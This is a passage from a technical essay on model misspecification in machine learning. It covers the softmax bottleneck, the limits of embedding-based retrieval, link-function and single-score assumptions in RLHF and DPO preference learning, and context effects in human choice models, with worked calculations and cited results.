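where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. At the fork, $g_x$ can stay near −1 for negative $z$, climb steeply around zero and stay near +1 for positive $z$. Half the draws then land near each correct angle and almost none in between.

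Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression*, compared these outputs on simulated and real data. In one simulation, the outcome was $x^3+50$ or $x^3-50$ with equal chance, and in another it was always $x^3$. Both had normal noise with a spread of 3. The real task was to predict a driver's steering angle from camera images. The table gives the average loss on test data in nats. (It can be negative because a density can exceed one.)

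| Output distribution | Two outcomes, 50 training examples | One outcome, 20 training examples | Real steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, constant spread | 144.46 | 2.70 | −2.00 |
| Normal, network sets the spread | 5.40 | 3.36 | −2.76 |
| Flow | 3.82 | 3.43 | −2.91 |
| Lowest possible | 3.21 | 2.52 | unknown |

The last row follows from the entropy of the simulated data. The calculation used for the fork also shows that no normal distribution can score below 5.33 on the data with two outcomes. The network that set its own spread scored 5.40 after only 50 examples, so a larger network or more data could have lowered its score by at most about 0.07. Cervera and colleagues call the limitation "independent of the expressiveness of the employed neural network". The flow also scored about 0.6 above the minimum set by the entropy, but more data could have brought it closer because its structure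 didn't prevent it from improving.

Simple assumptions did better in the other two columns. When there was only one outcome, all three models could represent the truth, and the one with the least to learn from 20 examples did best. On the real steering data, the flow beat the better of the two normal models by only 0.15, about the size of the uncertainty in the results. One likely reason is that forks are rare in recorded driving, so a model could steer between the lanes at every fork and still have a good average loss.

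Some standard safeguards would miss the problem too. Engineers often train several networks, or use a Bayesian network that keeps a range of plausible weights, and treat disagreement among the predictions as a warning. But if every network has the same normal output, they will all agree on 0. In the simulation with two outcomes, the Bayesian version of the constant-spread model had almost no uncertainty about its parameters, because it had correctly estimated the mean. Kato and colleagues make the same criticism of ensembles, whose members usually come from one hypothesis class.

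### Three kinds of assumption

The normal distribution at the fork is an assumption about the data themselves, and it rules out distributions that might occur. If the true distribution is one of these, the loss stops falling at a level above the minimum. Anyone who finds a better structure can measure the difference on new data. The Bradley–Terry model of preferences is restrictive in the same way. It gives each option a single score, so it can't represent people who usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

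Other assumptions connect the data to something nobody observes. Suppose a health agency trains a network to predict what share of each district's residents will test positive for a disease. The agency assumes the test detects 90% of infected people and never gives a false positive, so it models this share as $0.9f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the infection rate. In a district where 9% test positive, the agency concludes that 10% are infected. If the test really detects only 60% of infections, the correct figure is 15%.

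A model with the right detection rate would predict the same test results, so the two models have the same loss on any amount of data. In symbols, $S_1(f_1)=S_2(f_2)=p^*$ although $f_1\neq f_2$. The structural gap is zero, but the infection rate is still wrong. The error would affect the loss only if more than 90% of some district tested positive. Inferring what people want from what they do relies on assumptions like the one about the detection rate. Vowels similarly argues that in psychology a function can predict well without reflecting the structure of reality.

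Finally, every model depends on some assumption about how its training data relate to the conditions in which people use it. If hospitals switch to a more sensitive test next year, the agency's network will predict too few positive results, even though its loss on the old records hasn't changed. The problem will show up in results from the new test but not in held-out data from the old records. A flexible output distribution doesn't prevent this. Cervera and colleagues' flows fitted the data very well within the range of the training inputs and behaved arbitrarily outside it, because the training loss doesn't constrain a model where there are no data.

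### The softmax bottleneck

The line between $f$ and $S$ isn't always clear, and the last layer of a language model is a borderline case. The network computes a list $h_c$ of $d$ internal numbers from the context $c$, and each token $x$ has a list of weights $w_x$. The token's score is the dot product $h_c\cdot w_x$. The network can be any size, but the score always has this form.

If $d=1$ and three tokens have $w=-1$, 0 and 1, their scores are $-h$, 0 and $h$, so the middle token can never be the single most likely one, whatever $h$ the network outputs.

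*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) gives the general condition. The logarithms of the true probabilities form a matrix with a row for each context and a column for each token. The model's scores form a matrix of the same shape, but its rank (the number of independent patterns needed to build all the rows) is at most $d$. Adding a constant to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged, so the model has to match the true matrix only up to such constants. Yang and colleagues proved that a universal approximator can match it exactly if $d$ is at least the smallest rank that such shifts can give the true matrix, and that no network can if $d$ is smaller.

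They also tested two ways of enlarging a language model. One mixed several hidden lists $h_c$ before a single softmax, which makes the network more flexible but leaves the limit on rank in place. The other averaged the probabilities from several softmaxes, which removes the limit. Both versions had the same number of parameters. The results are perplexities, the exponential of the average loss, on two standard collections of text:

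| Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 58.95 | 65.40 |
| Mixing before the softmax | 57.55 | 65.98 |
| Mixing after the softmax | 55.97 | 63.33 |

Mixing after the softmax helped on both collections, while mixing before it helped on one and slightly hurt on the other. This looks like a clear case of a structural gap. The models had a few hundred dimensions and a vocabulary of at least 10,000 tokens.

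However, $d$ also grows when developers build larger models, and recent work suggests that moderate widths are enough. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a model with two dimensions can make any token the most likely one, however large the vocabulary. If the tokens lie around a circle, each is the furthest out in its own direction. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) shows that a width of $2k$ is necessary and sufficient to get as close as desired to every distribution in which $k$ tokens are equally likely. A width of 4,096 is therefore enough for any set of 2,048 equally likely tokens.

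Real text also seems to fit within these limits. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) counted which tokens followed each of about 84,000 contexts in the training data of Pythia, a family of language models. Izzo then fitted scores of rank 2,560 to those counts, with no other restriction. These scores matched the counts far better than any trained Pythia model did, including models with larger widths, so rank was not the main reason for the models' errors on these contexts. Izzo cautions that the result may not hold for a much larger set, since 84,000 contexts are few compared with the 300 billion predictions made in training.

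A narrow output layer can still slow down learning. Godey and Artzi trained eight language models with the same internal network and changed only the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. Each increase in rank lowered the loss, and the highest-rank model matched the lowest-rank model's final loss with a sixteenth of the data. They attribute this to the error signal, which has to pass back through the output layer to reach the rest of the network. In the models they measured, 95–99% of the signal's magnitude was lost on the way. They also invented a trivial language in which every text repeats one symbol. A network of width 576 can represent this language almost perfectly, but with 131,072 symbols, training failed at every learning rate they tried. The output layer's fixed form caused this optimization error, even though it didn't stop the network from representing the language.

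One way to classify such cases is to let everything that grows with the model grow without limit and see whether the restriction disappears. The softmax bottleneck does disappear, so for this debate it counts as functional approximation error, but the normal distribution at the fork remains as wrong as before.

### Search with one vector per document

Many search engines have a similar limit. One network turns each document into a vector of $d$ numbers, called an embedding, and another turns the query into a vector of the same length. The engine returns the $k$ documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's.

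Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how large $d$ must be if every possible set of $k$ documents out of $n$ is the right answer to some query. They required the right documents to score at least $2\gamma$ higher than the others, to allow for noise. Two queries with different answers must then be at least $2\gamma$ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere, so

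$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac1\gamma\right)^{d}.$$

For a million documents and $\gamma=0.1$, retrieving every set of ten requires at least 52 dimensions, and every set of 100 at least 425. But *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that $\gamma$ can't exceed roughly $1/(2\sqrt k)$ at any width. For sets of 100 that maximum is about 0.05, so the figure of 425 assumes a $\gamma$ that no number of dimensions can achieve. The paper also proves that a width proportional to $k\log n$ is enough to get close to the best possible $\gamma$. As with the softmax, a wider vector removes the limit that dimension imposes, and here going from a million documents to a billion raises the width needed by only about half.

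Embedding models nevertheless fail at some very easy searches. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short documents about what people like, with queries such as "Who likes apples?" that each have two right answers. Leading models with one vector per document found fewer than 20% of the answers even when they could return 100 documents. They also struggled with a version that had only 46 documents, although the researchers solved that version by optimizing 12-dimensional vectors directly.

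In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separated the two possible causes. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the known relevant documents to search directly for the best vector for each query. On nearly all of their 20 datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents. Trained networks rarely retrieved more than 50% for new queries. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, one network retrieved 98% of the relevant documents for its training queries and 25% for new ones.

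This is a failure to generalize, and better training might fix much of it. Some of the datasets had very few training queries (72 in the biology category of BRIGHT), and Wikum and colleagues say that their training setup accounts for part of the gap. On LIMIT, though, the single-vector network found 7% of the answers to new queries, while a model with a different structure found 99.8% after training on the same queries. That model keeps a separate vector for each token and matches each query vector to the most similar document vector. Good single vectors existed for the new queries too, so the change of structure helped mainly by making a good solution easier to learn.

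The width needed to fix a misspecified model can also be impractical. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) study queries that combine $m$ conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways, such as "red or blue, and cotton or linen". They construct cases in which single vectors need a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with $m$, while the total size of a multi-vector representation grows only like $m^6$. A wide enough vector would still work in principle, but for large $m$ it would be too big to store. The construction is far from ordinary product search, since even with $m=2$ each document has more than 700 million yes-or-no attributes.

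Agarwal and colleagues also built a more realistic shopping benchmark, on which multi-vector models stayed well ahead of single-vector models after additional training. They take this as evidence that the two structures fundamentally differ in what they can represent. This evidence is weaker than their theorem, because the gap on LIMIT looked similar and turned out to be mostly a problem of learning.

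### Changing the structure

Optimists have a good reply to much of this, which is that researchers chose the structure and can choose a better one. Either a flow or a softmax would work at the fork. Kato and colleagues likewise suggest relaxing assumptions to expand the hypothesis class, ideally until it includes the truth. For outcomes that researchers can record, they can now use general-purpose outputs that restrict the distribution very little, so with enough data they can largely avoid the kind of gap that Cervera and colleagues measured.

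But this reply amounts to dropping the claim that large networks make misspecification irrelevant. No network with a normal output, whatever its size, could have scored below 5.33 on the data with two outcomes. Somebody had to suspect the assumption, find an alternative and accept its drawbacks. Averaging up to 15 softmaxes made Yang and colleagues' training two to three times slower, and on 20 examples the flow did worse than the simplest normal model. Calling the redesigned models merely more expressive applies the word to the whole model, while the universal approximation theorem covers only $f$.

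Relaxing an assumption is also much more useful when data can show which version is better. Replacing the normal output with a flow reduced the test loss from 5.40 to 3.82, so the flow was clearly better. The health agency can't make such a comparison, because its model will fit the test results just as well if it drops the 90% figure and lets the detection rate take any value. If the highest share of positive tests in any district is 9%, the infection rate there could be anything from 9% to 100%. The agency could narrow that range only with outside information, for instance by giving a sample of residents a more accurate test.

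## Link functions and single scores in learning from preferences

Developers often train language models on people's judgments about which of two responses is better. A fixed rule connects those judgments to scores that nobody observes, however large the network is. The rule can exclude patterns that occur in real judgments, as the normal distribution does at the fork. It can also fit the judgments well but give the wrong scores, as with the health agency's detection rate.

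### Training a reward model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, review from a statistician's point of view. Annotators see a prompt $x$ and two responses, and mark the better one. A reward model then learns a score $r(x,y)$ for every response $y$. It is often a pretrained language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. The chance that $y$ beats $y'$ is

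$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and its link function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve from the travel-choice model. A gap of zero gives a win rate of 50%, and a gap of $\ln 4$ (about 1.39) gives 80%. Training fits the network by maximum likelihood. Adding the same number to every score does not change the probabilities, so the data can identify only differences between scores.

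Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the penalty has weight $\tau$, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

Both the order of the scores and the sizes of the gaps between them matter here. With $\tau=1$, if a response scores one point above another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by $e$. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It solves this formula for $r$, substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry model and trains the language model directly on the annotators' choices.

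Training can change anything inside $r$, but not the link function or the rule that a response has one score regardless of what annotators compare it with. DPO keeps both assumptions.

### What a wrong link does to the scores

Suppose people choose according to some increasing curve $\Phi$ other than the logistic, applied to the difference in true reward. With only two responses, this mismatch doesn't make the predictions worse, as in the travel-choice model, because an unrestricted network can output the score gap $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ that matches any win rate $p$.

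A third response takes this freedom away. Let $a$ be the true gap between responses A and B, and $b$ the true gap between B and C. Write $g(t)=\ln\frac{\Phi(t)}{1-\Phi(t)}$ for the score gap that reproduces the win rate at a true gap of $t$. The fitted gaps have to add up, so a perfect fit requires

$$g(a)+g(b)=g(a+b).$$

This is Cauchy's functional equation. If it holds for all gaps, the only increasing solutions are $g(t)=ct$ with a positive constant $c$, which makes $\Phi(t)=1/(1+e^{-ct})$. So the Bradley–Terry model can fit every set of true rewards only if the true link is a logistic curve, up to scale.

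Suppose annotators follow the logistic curve except that 10% of their answers are coin flips. The true link is then $\Phi(t)=0.05+0.9\,\sigma(t)$. If A scores $\ln 4$ higher than B, and B scores $\ln 4$ higher than C, the win rate is $0.05+0.9\times0.8=0.77$ for A over B and for B over C, and $0.05+0.9\times\frac{16}{17}\approx0.897$ for A over C.

| Comparison | True win rate | Bradley–Terry, fitted to the two steps | Bradley–Terry, fitted to all three pairs evenly |
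|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.759 |
| B over C | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.759 |
| A over C | 0.897 | 0.918 | 0.908 |

The model trained only on A versus B and B versus C overestimates how often A beats C. The model trained on all three pairs spreads its error across them, so each prediction is slightly wrong. The three scores can already take any values, so a larger network can't improve on the last column.

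The structural gap is only about 0.0005 nats per comparison. Annotators would have to compare these three responses roughly 4,000 times for a standard test at the 5% level to have an even chance of detecting it. The scores are distorted more than the predictions. Based on direct comparisons alone, one step looks like a gap of 1.21 and the double step like a gap of 2.16, which is only 1.79 times as large. And because no response can win more than 95% of the time, no directly measured gap can exceed $\ln 19\approx2.94$, however much better the response is. Developers could correct a uniform shrinkage of the scores by lowering $\tau$, but here larger gaps shrink more, so a policy trained on such scores would give too little extra weight to responses that are far better than the rest.

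The ranking holds up better. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores $s_i$ satisfy

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(s_i-s_j)=\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}\quad\text{for every response } i,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the true rate at which $i$ beats $j$. Each response's average predicted win rate therefore equals its actual average win rate, and a higher score always means a higher average. Voting theorists call a ranking by average win rate a Borda count, and Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that reward learning amounts to one. When a single true reward lies behind the choices, the response with the higher reward does better against every rival, so the Borda ranking is the true ranking even if the link is wrong.

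When sampling is uneven, the ranking can be wrong too. Suppose annotators compare only A with B, B with C, and C with a fourth response, D. D is truly the best, at 3.2 above C, while A is 2.77 above C. With the same 10% of random answers, the fitted scores put D 2.37 above C and A 2.42 above C. A comes out ahead because its lead over C is the sum of two small gaps, which random answers compress less than one large gap.

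### Estimating the link

If the logistic curve is doubtful, researchers can estimate the curve as well. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows how to do this for methods like DPO. Solving the formula for the ideal policy gives $r=\tau\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels between two responses to the same prompt, which leaves

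$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\Psi(t),\qquad t=\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

DPO fixes $\Psi$ as a logistic curve, whereas Kallus allows any increasing curve. Economists have studied models of this type since the 1980s, usually to estimate a few parameters. Kallus lets the policy be a neural network and aims only to find the best policy.

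Kallus proposes three training methods. Profiled SPO (PSPO) finds the increasing curve that best fits the annotators' choices for each candidate policy, and keeps the policy that allows the best fit. Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) estimates the curve by smoothing, so the predicted win rate at a given $t$ is a weighted average of the outcomes at nearby values. Ranking SPO (RSPO) needs no curve. It compares pairs with other pairs, since a larger $t$ should go with more frequent wins. The practical version of RSPO uses a logistic loss for easier training, which reintroduces some dependence on the logistic curve.

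These methods replace the logistic assumption with weaker ones. The policy class must contain the ideal policy. The comparisons must also cover enough combinations of at least three responses, or a stretched version of $t$ with a different curve would fit equally well. The third response, which also exposes a wrong link, makes the true gaps identifiable up to scale because, by Cauchy's equation again, only a rescaling of $t$ keeps them additive. A limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model then fixes the scale.

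The most doubtful assumption is that one curve applies to every prompt and every pair. Liu and colleagues describe models in which each annotator has a reliability $\beta$ that multiplies the score difference, so that $\beta=0$ means answering at random. A stable mixture of careful and careless annotators still produces a single increasing curve, which Kallus's methods can handle. But Liu and colleagues note that the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others, and then the curve varies. Kallus acknowledges that if the curve can vary freely between comparisons, apart from giving 50% at a score difference of zero, the data show only which response in each pair is better. That is generally not enough to recover the score differences of a flexible reward function.

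Kallus tested the methods on simulated choices from a link that averages two logistic curves, one shifted left by $s$ and the other shifted right. At $s=0$ the link is logistic. At $s=1.5$, annotators hardly notice small differences in score, so a gap of 1 gives a win rate of 56% and a gap of 2 gives 94%. With 1,000 comparisons and ten possible responses, all the methods did well at $s=0$, and OSPO did best throughout. DPO and RSPO got worse as $s$ grew, although RSPO was robust to small departures from the logistic curve. PSPO was less effective overall, but the change in link barely affected it.

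A second experiment used a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data. The model wrote two responses to each prompt. A separate reward model served as the true reward, and Kallus generated preferences from its scores using the same family of links. The methods again performed similarly under a logistic link, and DPO again deteriorated more than the new methods as the link moved away from logistic. This time RSPO was the most stable of the three new methods, and OSPO and PSPO were noisy. Kallus ran only four repetitions and advises reading the results qualitatively.

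Both experiments show that a badly wrong link can hurt DPO. No human made any of the choices, though, so the experiments don't measure how wrong the logistic link is for human annotators.

Extreme overparameterization does not remove the problem either. Yan, Chen and Yao (2025), in *Semiparametric M-estimation with overparameterized neural networks*, study a model in which the probability of a "yes" is $\phi(f(x)+\beta\cdot z)$, where $f$ is a very wide network, $\beta\cdot z$ is an ordinary weighted sum and $\phi$ is a fixed link. They prove that when the true link is different, training converges to the best-fitting model with the assumed link. The estimate of $\beta$ is approximately normal around its value in that model, so with more data the confidence interval shrinks around a value that generally differs from the true $\beta$.

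This is White's 1982 result applied to a modern network. If the model contained only $f$, the network could compensate for the wrong link, as it can with two responses. The weighted sum prevents this because it has to add to $f$ in a fixed way, much as the largest score gap among three responses has to equal the sum of the other two. The theorem doesn't cover preference data, but the mechanism is the same.

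### Preferences that go in a circle

Even with the right link function, one score per response may not be enough to represent annotators' preferences. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each annotator is consistent, but the pooled preferences form a cycle, a paradox that Condorcet described in the 18th century.

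No scores can reproduce these win rates. Each of the three gaps would have to be $\ln\frac{2/3}{1/3}=\ln 2$, but the gaps around a loop always sum to zero. Each response wins half of its comparisons on average, so under even sampling the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. The excess loss per comparison of two different responses is

$$\ln 2-\left[\tfrac23\ln\tfrac32+\tfrac13\ln 3\right]\approx0.693-0.637\approx0.057\text{ nats}.$$

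Neither a larger network nor Kallus's methods can close this structural gap, because each response still has a single score.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask how cycles interact with a network's internal features. A reward model computes features of each response and then a score from the features, so responses with identical features must get identical scores. For a given pair, let $p$ be the pooled win rate and $q=\sigma(\Delta r)$ the model's prediction. Let $\tilde p$ be the average of $p$ over all pairs that have the same features as this one. The excess loss is the average of

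$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Now split each logarithm, using $\ln\frac pq=\ln\frac{p}{\tilde p}+\ln\frac{\tilde p}{q}$. The second part is identical for all pairs with the same features. Averaging over those pairs therefore turns the $p$ in front of it into $\tilde p$, and the same goes for $1-p$. The result is

$$L(r)-L^*=\underbrace{E\big[D(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{E\big[D(\tilde p\,\|\,q)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

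The embedding loss is the information that the features don't capture. The agreement cost measures how badly a single score fits the preferences that remain visible. Finer features reduce the embedding loss, but they can reveal cycles that coarser features had averaged out. Dong and colleagues prove a lower limit on the agreement cost that grows with the frequency and strength of the visible cycles. They conclude that the best number of feature dimensions depends on the dataset and may be an intermediate value.

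The decomposition is correct, but this conclusion goes too far. Dong and colleagues assume that the features are nested, meaning that finer features keep every distinction that coarser ones make. Any scores that a model can compute from the coarser features are then also available with the finer ones, so the lowest attainable total loss can't rise. In the three-response cycle it doesn't move at all:

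| Features | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all three responses alike | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Treat A and C alike | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Distinguish all three | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Finer features only move the loss from one column to the other. The theorem therefore sets a lower bound on the loss of any reward model that gives each response a single score. That result is strong enough to count against the optimistic view, but it doesn't show that a richer model is worse.

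Dong and colleagues report that the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, both in simulations and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. In the simulations the features were nested by construction, so exactly fitted scores couldn't have produced this minimum. They fitted the scores by gradient descent with shrinking steps, which most likely stopped before reaching the best fit. In the DPO experiments they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group of responses with the same features. They didn't optimize anything for each dimension, so the total loss could easily rise as the dimension grew. Richer features might still do worse on new data because of estimation error, but that would be ordinary overfitting and would shrink with more data.

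How much cycles matter depends on how strong they are. Kaizhao Liu and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under a probabilistic model of preferences, the chance that a cycle exists approaches one exponentially fast. But a cycle with win rates of 55% adds only 0.005 nats of loss per comparison, less than a tenth of what a cycle with win rates of two thirds adds. For small margins, the added loss is roughly twice the square of the win rate's distance from 50%.

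### Models without a single score

Since the single score causes the floor, researchers have tried removing the score. A general preference model takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that the first is preferred. In a version that Yifan Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, the network gives each response a vector instead of a number, then combines the two vectors into a number that changes sign when the responses are swapped.

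Two dimensions are enough to reproduce the cycle above. Suppose the three responses are equally spaced around a circle, and the log-odds for a pair are $c\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle from the first response to the second. With $c=0.80$ and $\theta=120°$, the log-odds are $\ln 2$, and every win rate around the circle is exactly two thirds. With enough dimensions, such a model can match any set of pairwise win rates. A wrong link then doesn't make the predictions worse either, because each pair has its own log-odds, which need not equal the sum of the log-odds along a chain of other pairs.

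When preferences form a cycle, no response is best, but a developer still has to choose a policy. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the choice as a game between two policies, each scored by how often its responses are preferred to the other's. No other policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time. For the cycle of A, B and C, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. RLHF with evenly sampled comparisons would give all three responses the same score and leave the reference model unchanged. If that model gave A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, a policy that always gave C would beat it about 62% of the time.

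Other methods keep a single score for each response but define it directly from win rates. Liu and colleagues describe an objective by Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that rewards a policy for an increasing function of the probability that its responses beat those of the reference model. If that function is the probability itself, the policy maximizes its average win rate, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, take a similar approach to language model leaderboards, many of which rely on Bradley–Terry scores. They warn that these scores can be biased if the link is wrong or preferences form cycles. Their alternative doesn't need a link function. It estimates the win rates with any machine learning method, corrects for that method's errors, and then computes a summary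 that the evaluator has to choose, such as the Borda score.

The choice of summary can change the winner even when majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. A wins a majority against both rivals, so Nash learning would choose it. But B has an average win rate of 74% and A only 51%, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to evenly sampled pairs ranks B first. B may well be the better compromise, since it can be the first or second choice of 99% of annotators while A is the last choice of 49%. But many theorists consider respecting majorities a basic requirement, which RLHF violates.

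Jiancong Xiao and colleagues asked in 2025 why RLHF works so well in practice despite such violations. Part of their answer is that RLHF respects majorities when a single annotator judges each pair, because every win rate in the data is then 0 or 100%. A response that wins all its comparisons therefore also has the highest average, and the conflict between A and B disappears. This defense is weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" for each pair is just the one annotator who judged it. A reward model also generalizes across similar responses, which pools the judgments of many annotators, so intermediate win rates probably reappear in what the network learns.

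### Strong and weak preferences

A pooled win rate also hides how much people care. Suppose that for three quarters of annotators, response A is better than B by 1 unit of utility, while for the remaining quarter it is worse by 10, perhaps because it contains advice that is dangerous for them. On average A is worse by 1.75. If each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, A still wins

$$0.75\,\sigma(1)+0.25\,\sigma(-10)\approx0.55$$

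of the comparisons, and a reward model gives it the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues described this general problem. When people differ in ways that the reward model doesn't see, it aggregates their preferences by Borda count rather than by average utility.

With two responses, the Bradley–Terry model fits this win rate perfectly, so the structural gap is zero and the loss does not reveal the problem. A general preference model would predict the same 55%, and Nash learning would also choose A. Removing the single score therefore solves the problem of cycles but not this one.

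In 2025, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang measured the possible damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy that a method produces. They assumed that each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with steepness $\beta$. They proved that Nash learning has a distortion of about $\beta/2$, the best possible. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about $\beta$. When the policy has to stay near a reference model, their distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ or even without limit, depending on how developers sample the pairs. Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases.

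More data of the same kind would not help, because annotators would also produce a 55% win rate if they all preferred A by 0.19. Records of who gave each answer would help, and Liu and colleagues review reward models that learn separate scores for individuals or groups. But these scores still depend on the link function. Under the logistic curve, the annotators who dislike A by 10 units would choose it about once in 22,000 comparisons, and if they disliked it by 5 units, about once in 150. An annotator who judges 20 pairs and never picks such a response could easily belong to either group, so the estimated strength of the dislike comes mostly from the assumed curve or from other assumptions about people's utilities.

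## Predicting human choices as rationality constraints are lifted

If the goal is only to predict choices, it doesn't matter whether the scores inside a model are true utilities. A theory of rational choice then hurts prediction only if it rules out things people actually do. Researchers have measured this effect by removing a theory's assumptions one at a time and letting neural networks learn whatever the theory leaves open.

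### Independence of irrelevant alternatives and regularity

The binary logit model extends to longer menus with a softmax. Each option $x$ gets a score $v_x$ from its own features, and people choose it with probability proportional to $e^{v_x}$. On every menu $S$ that contains both $x$ and $y$, the odds between them are then

$$\frac{P(x\mid S)}{P(y\mid S)}=e^{v_x-v_y},$$

whatever else is on offer. This property is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is a strong assumption, but it saves a lot of data. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, give an example in which people facing three options choose $a$ 80% of the time and $b$ and $c$ 10% each. Under independence, $a$ must beat $b$ eight times in nine when $c$ is missing. Without some such assumption, the choices from three options reveal nothing about the choice between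 two.

The property fails easily. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepHalo*, use a made-up drinks market in which half the buyers want a cola, and almost all of those prefer Pepsi to Coke. When only Coke and 7-Up are on sale, each has a 50% share. When Pepsi is also on sale, Coke's share drops to 1% and 7-Up's stays at 50%.

A random-utility model can describe this market. It assumes that each buyer ranks all the drinks, possibly differently each time, and takes the highest-ranked drink on sale. The logit model is a special case. All random-utility models obey a weaker rule called regularity, under which adding an option never raises the share of another. This is because a buyer who picks Coke from a large menu ranks it above everything else there, and so would also pick it from a smaller menu that included it.

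People sometimes violate regularity too. In the decoy effect, adding a clearly worse version of an option to the menu makes the original more popular. In the compromise effect, a middle option gains from having extremes on both sides. These are two of several context effects, in which the other options change how attractive an option is relative to its rivals.

### The compromise task

*Consideration Circuits* (Xiao and Jia, 2026) studies an extreme version of the compromise effect, in which item 3 loses to either item 1 or item 2 alone but wins when all three are on offer.

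Suppose a network of any size scores each item separately. The softmax then gives the items positive weights $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, which are the same on every menu. The right answers on the three menus therefore have probabilities

$$\frac{a_1}{a_1+a_3},\qquad \frac{a_2}{a_2+a_3},\qquad \frac{a_3}{a_1+a_2+a_3}.$$

Only the ratios of the weights matter, so let $a_3=1$ and $z=a_1+a_2$. The smaller of $a_1$ and $a_2$ is at most $z/2$, so at least one of the first two probabilities is at most $z/(z+2)$. The third is $1/(1+z)$. As $z$ grows, the first bound rises and the second falls, so the smallest of the three probabilities is highest when the bounds are equal, at $z=\sqrt2$, where both are $\sqrt2-1\approx0.414$. The proof assumes only that the network assigns positive weights that don't depend on the menu.

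Random-utility models do slightly better. If such a model errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on every menu, it picks item 3 over item 2 with probability at most $\varepsilon$. By regularity, it also picks item 3 from the full menu with probability at most $\varepsilon$. But item 3 is the correct choice from the full menu, so the model must pick it with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Therefore $\varepsilon$ is at least 1/2. A population in which half the people rank the items 1, 2, 3 and the other half 3, 2, 1 reaches this limit.

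| Menu | Right answer | Softmax with the best worst case | Softmax with the lowest average loss | Best random-utility model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.414 | 0.618 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.414 | 0.618 | 0.5 |
| All three | 3 | 0.414 | 0.236 | 0.5 |

If the three menus were equally common, maximum likelihood training would produce the fourth column. The resulting model's average loss is 0.80 nats, barely better than the 0.83 from random guessing. A perfect model would have a loss of zero, so all 0.80 nats are a structural gap. Real compromise effects shift some people's choices instead of reversing everyone's, so the gap on real data is much smaller.

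### Scores that depend on the menu

As in classification, a softmax can reproduce practically any probabilities, provided that the score $u_j(S)$ of item $j$ can depend on the whole menu $S$. Daniel McFadden and colleagues described this universal logit model in 1977, but it has too many parameters to be practical. Seshadri and colleagues count $(n-2)2^{n-1}+1$ free parameters for $n$ items, against $n-1$ for the ordinary logit. With 20 items, that is about 9.4 million against 19, and an analyst would have to observe choices from each of more than a million menus.

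There are many models in between. The score breaks down into

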